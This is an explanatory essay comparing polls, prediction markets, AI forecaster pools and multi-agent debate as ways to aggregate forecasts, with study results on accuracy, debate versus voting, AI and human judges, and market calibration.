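Voting discards information about confidence. If three agents think an event is 55% likely and two think it is 5% likely, the majority votes Yes even though the mean is 35%. But voting takes little compute and is hard to beat on questions with definite answers. Multi-agent debate often ends with a vote. Under some assumptions, the rounds of argument don't change average accuracy, so any gain over a single agent comes from the vote.

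### Polls against markets among people

The best evidence on polls and markets comes from a forecasting tournament about world events that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments with them. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to an order-book market or to a "prediction poll", in which forecasters stated probabilities and saw their Brier scores. Some poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams. Over two seasons, the participants forecast 261 events.

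In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined their forecasts with a better formula, which favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and then recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the comparison excluded the project's "superforecasters", who had ranked in the top 2%, so they did not contribute to this result.

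*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested superforecasters and ordinary forecasters on 136 questions from the tournament's last season, with separate groups of each in a market and in team polls. The market was an LMSR with b = 250, and traders started with $10,000 of play money. The full formula for combining ordinary forecasters' poll answers used only the most recent 20% of forecasts, gave the most accurate person about 16 times the weight of a middling one, and extremized with a = 1.5. For the superforecaster polls, a was 1.32.

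The table shows the Brier scores. They run from 0 to 2, because this version adds up the squared errors for every outcome.

| Forecasters | Market price | Poll, simple mean | Poll, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 in the market, 430 in polls) | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Elite (122 in the market, 139 in polls) | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

Using elite forecasters improved the score by about 0.045, far more than chance would explain. Using the poll with the full formula instead of the market improved it by only 0.015, which could easily be luck (p = 0.13). Even a simple average of two elite teams (24 to 28 people) scored 0.176, better than the best formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters.

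This experiment also used a better market. In the previous season, Atanasov and colleagues had randomly assigned people to an order-book market or an LMSR market, and over 147 questions the LMSR market scored better, at 0.211 against 0.245 for the order book. The better market probably explains why polls had a clear lead in 2017 but only a doubtful one in 2024.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of separate answers. Forecasters in the polls could discuss questions with their teammates, while the traders worked independently. The researchers also assigned ordinary forecasters at random but let many elite ones choose their own group, and 85 of the 107 veterans picked the polls.

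Much of the elite polls' lead also came from extremizing, which anyone can apply to a market price. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the elite market's prices with the same a = 1.32, its score fell from 0.173 to 0.161, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the polls. The market's prices reflected nearly as much information as the polls did, but they were too close to 50%.

Prices can also leave out some of what traders believe. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) collected traders' stated beliefs as well as their trades. Combining the beliefs with the prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone.

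### Pooling the forecasts of AI models

The early evidence for AI models came from simple medians. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models about 31 questions from a tournament with 925 human forecasters. The models' median was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the human median, although 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference. In a second study, they showed the human median to two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and let them revise their forecasts. Accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better than having the models revise their own.

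By November 2025 a more elaborate system had caught up with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which was built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news separately, and each writes a forecast with its reasons. A supervisor agent then looks for points on which they disagree, such as how often similar events have happened before, and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the mean of the ten. It then extremizes the result with a = √3, partly because language models give probabilities too close to 50%. For example, a model may give 60% when 85% would be right.

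Alur and colleagues tested these steps on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws questions from prediction markets and data series. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 (on the usual scale of 0 to 1), and the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, about the same as the median. A supervisor that could run its own searches scored 0.1125, but one that only reviewed the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean, because it gave too much attention to unusual opinions. Extremizing helped more than the supervisor did. The finished system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median scored 0.1110, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

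The system did less well on 1,610 forecasts about events in busy prediction markets, where it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. But an average that gave about a third of the weight to the system and two-thirds to the price scored 0.106, so the system had evidently found some information missing from the price.

These ten forecasts came from copies of one system. An organizer with access to different models can also learn how much weight to give each. Douven fitted weights for 15 models on 160 older questions from Manifold and tested them on 94 that settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted forecast beat every individual model and all the simple formulas. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, sorted into 16 groups. In 11 groups, a weighted combination of two weaker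 models matched or beat the group's strongest model. Each group contained about 70 pairs of weaker models on average, so this doesn't mean that any two will do. Adding more models brought no consistent improvement.

Pooling can also make answers worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had 20 models and several human experts rank business ventures, then combined the rankings by standard methods such as Borda counts, which give points for each place in a ranking and add them up. Every pool, even one of only the top three models, did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an organizer would have had to know beforehand that Gemini was the model to use.

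Metaculus, a forecasting platform, found a similar limit in a spring 2026 tournament that compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' answers. A score of zero means the bots and the humans did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but much larger teams did clearly worse because they had to include weaker bots. In the human experiments, too, a few good forecasters did better than a crowd.

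### How AI forecasters compare with experts and markets now

In late 2026 the best AI forecasters are about level with the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The bot team at Metaculus scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Its latest score is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The bots matched the professionals only as a team, since four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

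Results on ForecastBench are similar. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argued that superforecasters were still well ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions. That system is itself a pool, in which several models forecast and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. However, the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

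These leading systems are mostly specialized. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

Market prices have been harder to beat than experts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on questions taken from prediction markets, so they could match the market by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had scored worse than the price they were given. None had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

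### The reply from the market side

Defenders of markets can point out that some of the AI forecasters' success depends on market prices. On the 76 questions in the 2025 test that came from prediction markets, the system that Alur and colleagues describe scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. The superforecasters scored 0.074, so the system roughly matched them on these questions only when it could see the price. But even without seeing the price, the system beat it, since the price scored 0.096.

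A poll also needs an organizer to decide whom to ask, how much weight each person gets, when a forecast is too old to count and how far to extremize. The Good Judgment Project could fit these settings to 346 settled questions from three seasons. Someone starting a poll of newly released AI models has no such record, and weights that suited last year's models may not suit this year's. In a market, traders gain or lose influence by betting, although their wealth also takes time to reflect their skill.

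Markets also respond to news without an organizer having to ask for new forecasts. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the price of a contract on its release before the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. A poll's result doesn't change until people revise their forecasts, which is why the Good Judgment Project's formula discarded so many old ones. This advantage matters less with AI agents, since a program can ask them all again every hour, though that takes more computing.

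Polls have a harder time than markets reaching people the organizer doesn't know about. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade in a market, including someone with inside knowledge whom the organizer would not have thought to ask. The elite polls did well because three earlier seasons had shown who the good forecasters were. They could not have included an unknown expert who turned up for a single question.

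Finally, a formula uses only the probabilities, not the evidence behind them. In Galanis's example of the company with three countries, trading could bring the price close to 1, but the mean of the separate answers is 25%. Extremizing with a = 1.5 makes the forecast worse by lowering it to 16%. A formula tuned to this puzzle could get it right, but only if its designer already knew how to combine the signals.

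## The case for letting agents argue

A vote, an average or a price shows what the participants conclude but not why. Suppose five AI agents must say whether 2,047 is a prime number. Four say yes, and the fifth says no because 2,047 is 23 × 89. A vote gives the wrong answer by four to one. In a market, the fifth agent could bet against the others, but they would see only that somebody disagreed. If the agents can talk, the fifth can show the others the two factors, and they can multiply them to confirm that it is right.

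Debate can help because an answer is often easier to check than to find. An agent that could not find a proof may still be able to follow it, and an agent that made a mistake may recognize it once another agent points to the faulty step. Debaters can also state facts that traders would have to infer from price changes.

### Peer debate and debate before a judge

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In peer debate, the kind of multi-agent debate that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, no agent has a side to defend. Between rounds, a program copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the others' prompts, and the agents vote after the last round.

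Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the other procedure in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, chooses between the answers. The procedure is meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't check unaided. It depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

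### Why peer debate may add nothing to a vote

The main objection to peer debate is that most of its apparent benefit comes from the vote at the end (Choi, Zhu and Li, *Debate or Vote*, 2025).

The argument uses a simple model in which each agent's beliefs are an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. Once every agent has answered, it adds one matching ball to its urn for each answer, including its own. An answer that many agents give therefore becomes more likely in the next round.

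Suppose there are three agents, and each has three balls marked with the right answer and two marked with a wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 60%. After one round, each urn contains eight balls, and there are four possible results:

| Agents that answer correctly | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
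| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly 60%. The three new balls are right 60% of the time, the same proportion as the five old ones, so adding them can't change the proportion on average. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Some debates will lead the agents to the truth and others will lead them away from it, and on average the two effects cancel.

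A vote does help. The majority of these three agents is right 64.8% of the time if they vote before any debate, and about 64.2% of the time if they vote after one round. The debate makes the vote slightly worse because all three agents have added the same balls, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. Choi and colleagues show that this holds if the agents start out identical and all read each other's answers. It can fail if each agent reads only some of the others. Suppose three agents stand in a line and only neighbors communicate. Each starts with one right ball and one wrong ball, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. The beliefs along the line become 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent's belief is above the average of the three, so its expected belief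 falls in the next round. Breaking the symmetry between agents can therefore make an agent worse as well as better.

The model also leaves out the reasons that agents are supposed to give each other in a debate. Each answer adds one ball, whether it comes with a proof or is a guess. The theorem describes what happens if agents only count each other's answers, and experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do more than that.

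### What happened on benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which text is more helpful or harmless. They used five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
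|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote scored higher than debate with both models, but Qwen's result depended heavily on two benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On school mathematics, the scores were 94% and 89%. On the other five benchmarks combined, two rounds of debate scored slightly higher than the vote, 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still led on those five.

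The average accuracy of the individual agents mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but it sometimes fell. Qwen's agents dropped from 49% to 40% on formal logic over five rounds, which suggests that the discussion was hurting their accuracy.

Larger models gave similar results. With five copies of Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and a single round of debate scored within about a point of each other on each of four benchmarks. Debate did better than voting when Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists. On medical questions, these agents scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting.

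Some earlier studies found a clear advantage for debate. Choi and colleagues think this was partly because of how those studies' software picked out the final answer from each response. When they used the software from one earlier study on school mathematics, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told the agents to write their answers in a standard format, voting won by 94% to 89%. The earlier software had marked many correct answers wrong, apparently more often before the debate than after it.

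Debate also takes more computation, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compared a vote among seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.4% by voting and 74.8% by debating. On a harder set of problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.7% by voting and 86.4% by debating. Debate used more than twice as much text in both tests.

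Yoa and colleagues got better results by using debate selectively. In their system, one agent answers first and consults another only if the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer show that it is unsure. On the 500 problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, using about a fifth as much text as the vote.

### When an argument counts for more than a vote

Another theorem seems to contradict the first. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions a debate is more likely to reach the right answer than a vote among the agents' opening answers. Each of their agents treats the others' responses as evidence about the right way to understand the question, instead of just counting answers.

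For example, suppose an agent considers two approaches to a problem, one right and one wrong, equally likely to be correct. It reads two sketchy responses, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone using the wrong approach. It also reads a careful proof, which is ten times as likely to come from someone using the right one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for the right approach are 10 to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1. The agent should be 82% confident in the right approach, even though a vote would go two to one against it.

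The theorem assumes that the right approach leads to correct answers more often than any other, that it fits the question best, and that no agent rules it out in advance. It also assumes that the agents' responses are independent of each other once the approach is fixed, and that at least one opening response fits the right approach better than it fits any other.

Yoa and colleagues point out that the two theorems are compatible. Debate is neutral if all the agents are alike and treat every answer equally, and it can help if one agent has a good argument and the others give it more weight. But the conditions under which debate helps are demanding. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that responses may not be independent if agents copy each other or share strong biases, and copies of one model probably share biases. The agents must also find good arguments more convincing than bad ones. If the two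 sketchy responses had been right and the impressive one wrong, the same calculation would have left the agent only 18% confident in the right answer.

### Confidence, variety and practice at criticism

Several groups have since tried to make agents favor good answers. One way is to have them state how sure they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that the expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more often right and agents give them more weight. In the urn example, suppose each right answer adds a whole ball, but each wrong one only half a ball because the agent giving it was less sure. The expected belief then rises from 60% to about 64% in one round.

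Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to score their own confidence accurately from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. They also started debates with more varied answers by drawing ten and keeping the five that differed most. For Qwen, this raised the chance of at least one correct opening answer from 79% to 91%. Variety improves the starting point, but if the agents then merely count answers, their expected belief in the correct answer still stays the same from round to round.

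Combining the two methods produced modest gains. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen scored 76.9%, compared with 76.4% for a vote and 72.7% for ordinary debate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that Zhu and colleagues had not used in training, Qwen scored 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a vote. Llama improved more on GPQA, from 29.0% to 35.2%.

Agents can also practice judging between conflicting solutions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, then showed it two of them and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer. All three models they trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, became better at debate and at solving problems alone.

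Liu and colleagues add a step to the urn model to explain the improvement. After reading the others' answers, each agent adds extra balls based on its criticism of them. If an agent adds one extra ball that is right 80% of the time, its expected belief in the correct answer rises from 60% to about 62%. If the ball is right only 60% of the time, the expected belief stays at 60%. The gains shrink with each round because a new ball makes less difference to a fuller urn. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. This could explain why debates often do best after a round or two and then get worse.

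### Debate needs a right answer to rescue

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how often debate can improve on a vote. A vote fails when no agent has the right answer, or when one does but the others outvote it. Debate has the best chance of helping in the second case.

Suppose a group answers 100 questions. The vote is right on 70, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the other 15. If, after debate, the group adopts 6 of the correct minority answers, finds 1 answer that nobody had, and abandons 3 answers it had right, the net gain is 4 questions. With only 5 correct minority answers, the same rates would have produced almost no gain.

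Zhao and colleagues found that debate tended to beat voting by more when the agents' opening answers included more right answers that were outvoted. This is a correlation, so other differences between the groups may explain part of it. The researchers also formed groups by making small random changes to a model's weights and choosing agents that got different questions right. In tests with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, these groups did better overall than ordinary debaters.

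With Qwen3-4B, even ordinary debate beat voting on the same computing budget, averaging 74.8% over eight tests to voting's 71.6%. But most of this lead came from one set of 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained almost nothing from debate. Better models may be better at recognizing a good argument. Nearly all of these experiments used models that were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so debate among the strongest current models might work better.

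### Human and AI judges

Debate before a judge depends on the judge recognizing the better argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in five experiments and with several AI models.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, each pair containing one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

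Carro and colleagues wanted to see whether debate could overcome mistaken beliefs, so they had about half the judges start with one. For instance, a judge who believed that supersonic airliners never existed would tend to accept that US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s was only about research, and reject the claim that it restricted an existing market.

Among people who read a debate about the same pair of statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore helped more than one-sided advice, but people who read debates still did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing.

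The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The table shows the judges' accuracy when Carro and colleagues did not give them mistaken beliefs beforehand.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
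| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain than the people did. All but Gemma were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate.

Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into each AI judge's instructions, true for half the judges and false for the other half, which brought the judges' accuracy before the debate down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These instructions imitate human belief imperfectly. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a model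 that did not change its mind may just have been following instructions.

### When agents follow the majority

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two was about three times as likely to change its answer as a judge in the majority. Better arguments don't fully explain why dissenters switched. Dissenters who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 17.7% of the time, even though those who were right had reported slightly more confidence.

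Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panel had seven judges drawn from different models. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds made the difference. People gained nothing from discussing a debate after reading it. They did best when they voted and the votes of more confident people counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

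Traders can fail the way these judges do, because a market pools private information only if each trader adds its own to the price. A trader who buys just because the price has risen adds nothing, like a debater who adopts the most common answer without checking the reasons for it. The price may then move toward certainty although nobody has learned anything new, and a trader who knows better may take the movement as evidence against its own view.

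## Whether a market price can be read as a probability

A price of 70 cents, which news reports often present as a 70% chance, is accurate as a probability only if the market is calibrated. Researchers can check calibration once enough contracts have settled. Economists also disagree about whether a price matches traders' average belief.

### From traders' beliefs to a price

The economist Charles Manski questioned whether a market price can be read as a probability in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006). In his model, traders have equal budgets, care only about average profit and disagree about how likely the event is. Each trader spends their whole budget on Yes if they think the chance is higher than the price, or on No if they think it is lower.

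Suppose 100 traders have $1 each and the price of Yes is 0.70. If 70 of them want Yes, their $70 buys 100 shares. The other 30 buy No at 0.30, so their $30 also buys 100 shares. The two sides have to match because every Yes share needs a No share. If only 60 traders wanted Yes, demand for No shares would exceed demand for Yes shares, and the price of Yes would fall. In this model, a price of 0.70 means that 70% of the traders put the chance above 70%. It doesn't show how far anyone's belief is from 70%.

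The average belief is lowest if the 70 buyers of Yes think the chance is barely above 70% and the other 30 think the event is impossible. It is then 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0, or 0.49. It is highest if the buyers of Yes are certain and the others think the chance is barely below 70%, which gives 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.91. For any price p, the same steps give

lowest average belief = p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²

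highest average belief = p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²

At a price of 0.50, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At 0.95 the range is much narrower, from about 0.90 to just under 1.

The model can also produce prices that are too close to 50%. If traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, the average belief is 90%, but the price settles at about 83 cents because about 83% of traders hold beliefs above that price. If the beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 20% instead, the average is 10% and the price is about 17 cents.

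Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that under more plausible assumptions the price and the average belief are usually close. Manski's traders bet everything they have on the smallest disagreement with the price. A Kelly bettor bets more when the disagreement is larger. With wealth W and belief q, this trader buys

W × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

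shares of Yes, where a negative number means buying No. These orders cancel out when p equals the average belief, with richer traders counting for more. If wealth has nothing to do with belief, p is the plain average. For example, suppose 70 traders think the chance is 71% and 30 think it is zero. Manski's traders would set a price of 70 cents, while Kelly bettors would set one of about 50 cents, which is the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price also stays near the average under several other attitudes to risk, though less so when traders disagree widely.

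People who run markets among AI agents can write the betting rule, so they have some control over how the price relates to the agents' beliefs. But even a price that equals the average belief may be a poor probability, because when each agent holds a different part of the evidence, the average can be less extreme than all the evidence together warrants. Checking for this error requires comparing prices with outcomes.

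### Measuring calibration by topic and time

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, made this comparison for 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the trades by topic, by the time left until the contract closed and by the size of the trade, leaving out prices below 5 cents or above 95. For each group, Le then fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = c + s × log-odds of the price

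The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The number c shifts every probability toward Yes or No. The number s is called the slope. Prices are too close to 50% if the slope is above 1, and too extreme if it is below 1. Prices are calibrated if c is 0 and s is 1.

When c is 0, this equation is the extremizing formula that poll organizers use, with s as the exponent. The slope s is therefore the amount of extremizing that would have corrected the prices. A 70-cent price implies odds of about 2.33 to 1. With a slope of 1.83, the corrected odds are 2.33 to the power 1.83, which is about 4.7 to 1, or 83%. With a slope of 0.69, an 80-cent price becomes about 72%.

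The table shows Le's slopes for Kalshi at six of the nine time ranges.

| Topic | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
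| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every range. Based on the slope alone, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closed had about an 83% chance of paying out. Le suggests that traders with strong, opposing political convictions may keep prices away from the extremes, similar to what happens in Manski's model, but the data can't confirm this explanation. Polymarket showed the same pattern, with an average slope of 1.45 for politics and 1.06 for both sports and crypto.

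Weather prices were too extreme in the final two days, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found a similar error in contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the hottest part of the day, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied.

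On average, prices were most compressed when markets were furthest from closing. The mean slope across all of Le's groups rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before. Entertainment was an exception, and finance prices were most compressed between a week and a month before closing.

Le also checked these results without assuming a particular equation. A price of 75 cents corresponded to a frequency of 89% in politics and 69% in weather. The average gap between price and frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and at most 2.2 in any other topic.

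Yet a badly calibrated price can still contain a lot of information. Political prices had the best Brier score of the six topics, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sports, because they were unusually good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. In Le's breakdown of the score, poor calibration accounts for 0.024 of the 0.119, so ideal recalibration would have lowered it to about 0.095.

These slopes are less certain than the number of trades suggests. One election can produce thousands of trades that all turn out right or wrong together, and Le's Kalshi political data contain only about 850 separate events. After allowing for this, Le found that about half the variation in slopes between groups was noise. The "politics" category also covers contracts with different slopes. Across the time ranges, slopes ran from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64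 for those on the Trump administration.

### Large trades in political markets

In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that prices were less well calibrated in large trades than in small ones. Economists usually expect large trades to improve prices, since people with good information have reason to bet more. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. By the slope alone, a 70-cent price would imply a chance of about 73% if it came from a single-contract trade and 81% if it came from a large one.

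The gap appeared in all nine time ranges and averaged 0.53, so it did not arise only because large trades were more common when prices were worse. It also remained when Le treated all the trades on one event as a single observation, though the uncertainty range was then wide, from 0.12 to 1.80.

The result did not replicate on Polymarket. The gap there was 0.28 when Le treated trades as independent, but grouping trades by contract gave a plausible range of −0.31 to 1.12. The typical political trade was about the same size on both platforms, so larger bets on Kalshi don't explain the difference. The evidence does not yet support a general rule that big bets make political prices worse.

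Trade size affects the headline result because the slopes in the table weight each trade by its number of contracts. A trade of 1,000 contracts counts 1,000 times as much as a trade of one. Counting each trade once lowers the political slope in the two-to-seven-day range by 0.54, to about 1.29. A 70-cent price then corresponds to a probability of about 75% instead of 83%.

### Cheap contracts and the favorite-longshot bias

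When prices are too close to 50%, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Researchers call this the favorite-longshot bias and have studied it in horse racing since the 1940s. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) looked for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the shares until settlement. Their finding depended on how they averaged the purchases.

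| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent (pooled) | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An "event" here is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts. The 2024 presidential election was one event, with a separate contract for each candidate.

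The grouping can change whether the average return is a gain or a loss. Suppose two events have one contract each, and buying either contract cheaply gains 20%. A third event has eight contracts, and buying any of them cheaply loses 20%. The average over the ten contracts is a loss of 12%, because the third event counts eight times. The average over the three events is a gain of about 7%. If traders spent $50 on each of the first two events and $900 on the third, they lost $160 of their $1,000, or 16%.

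Much the same thing happened on Polymarket. Returns on cheap purchases tended to be lower for events with many contracts and for events that attracted a lot of money for such purchases. Giving every event equal weight removed both effects. The three averages suit different purposes. The pooled return describes what happened to a typical dollar, while the other two describe a typical contract and a typical event.

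The pooled loss is the largest of the three figures but the least certain. Its confidence interval includes zero, so traders may have broken even on cheap contracts or made a small profit. A share bought for 5 cents pays 20 times its cost if it wins, so one upset in a heavily traded event could change the total considerably. The gains on expensive contracts were small but positive under all three methods.

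Large percentage losses can also come from tiny errors in probability. The pooled loss of 19.3% corresponds to prices only 0.23 percentage points too high on average, because most shares cost very little. With equal weight on each contract, cheap shares lost money even though they paid out 0.24 points more often than their prices implied. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a true chance of 0.5%, and another costs 9 cents and has a true chance of 10%. The first loses 50% on average and the second gains 11%, so the average return is about −19%, even though the average price is 0.25 points below the average true chance. An error this small hardly affects a Brier score, but it matters a great deal to someone who buys cheap contracts.

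The bias also varied by topic. In politics, cheap purchases lost 46% when pooled and 16% when each contract counted equally, and both losses were statistically clear. Losses in crypto were smaller but also clear under both methods. In sports, cheap purchases gained 18% when pooled, but the confidence interval, from −75% to +111%, is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Cheap weather purchases gained 25% when pooled but lost 25% when each contract counted equally. Politics is therefore where both studies find the clearest evidence that prices are too close to 50%.

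### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats, the market favorites, won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) notes that Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that the market's favorite won in 98% of races.

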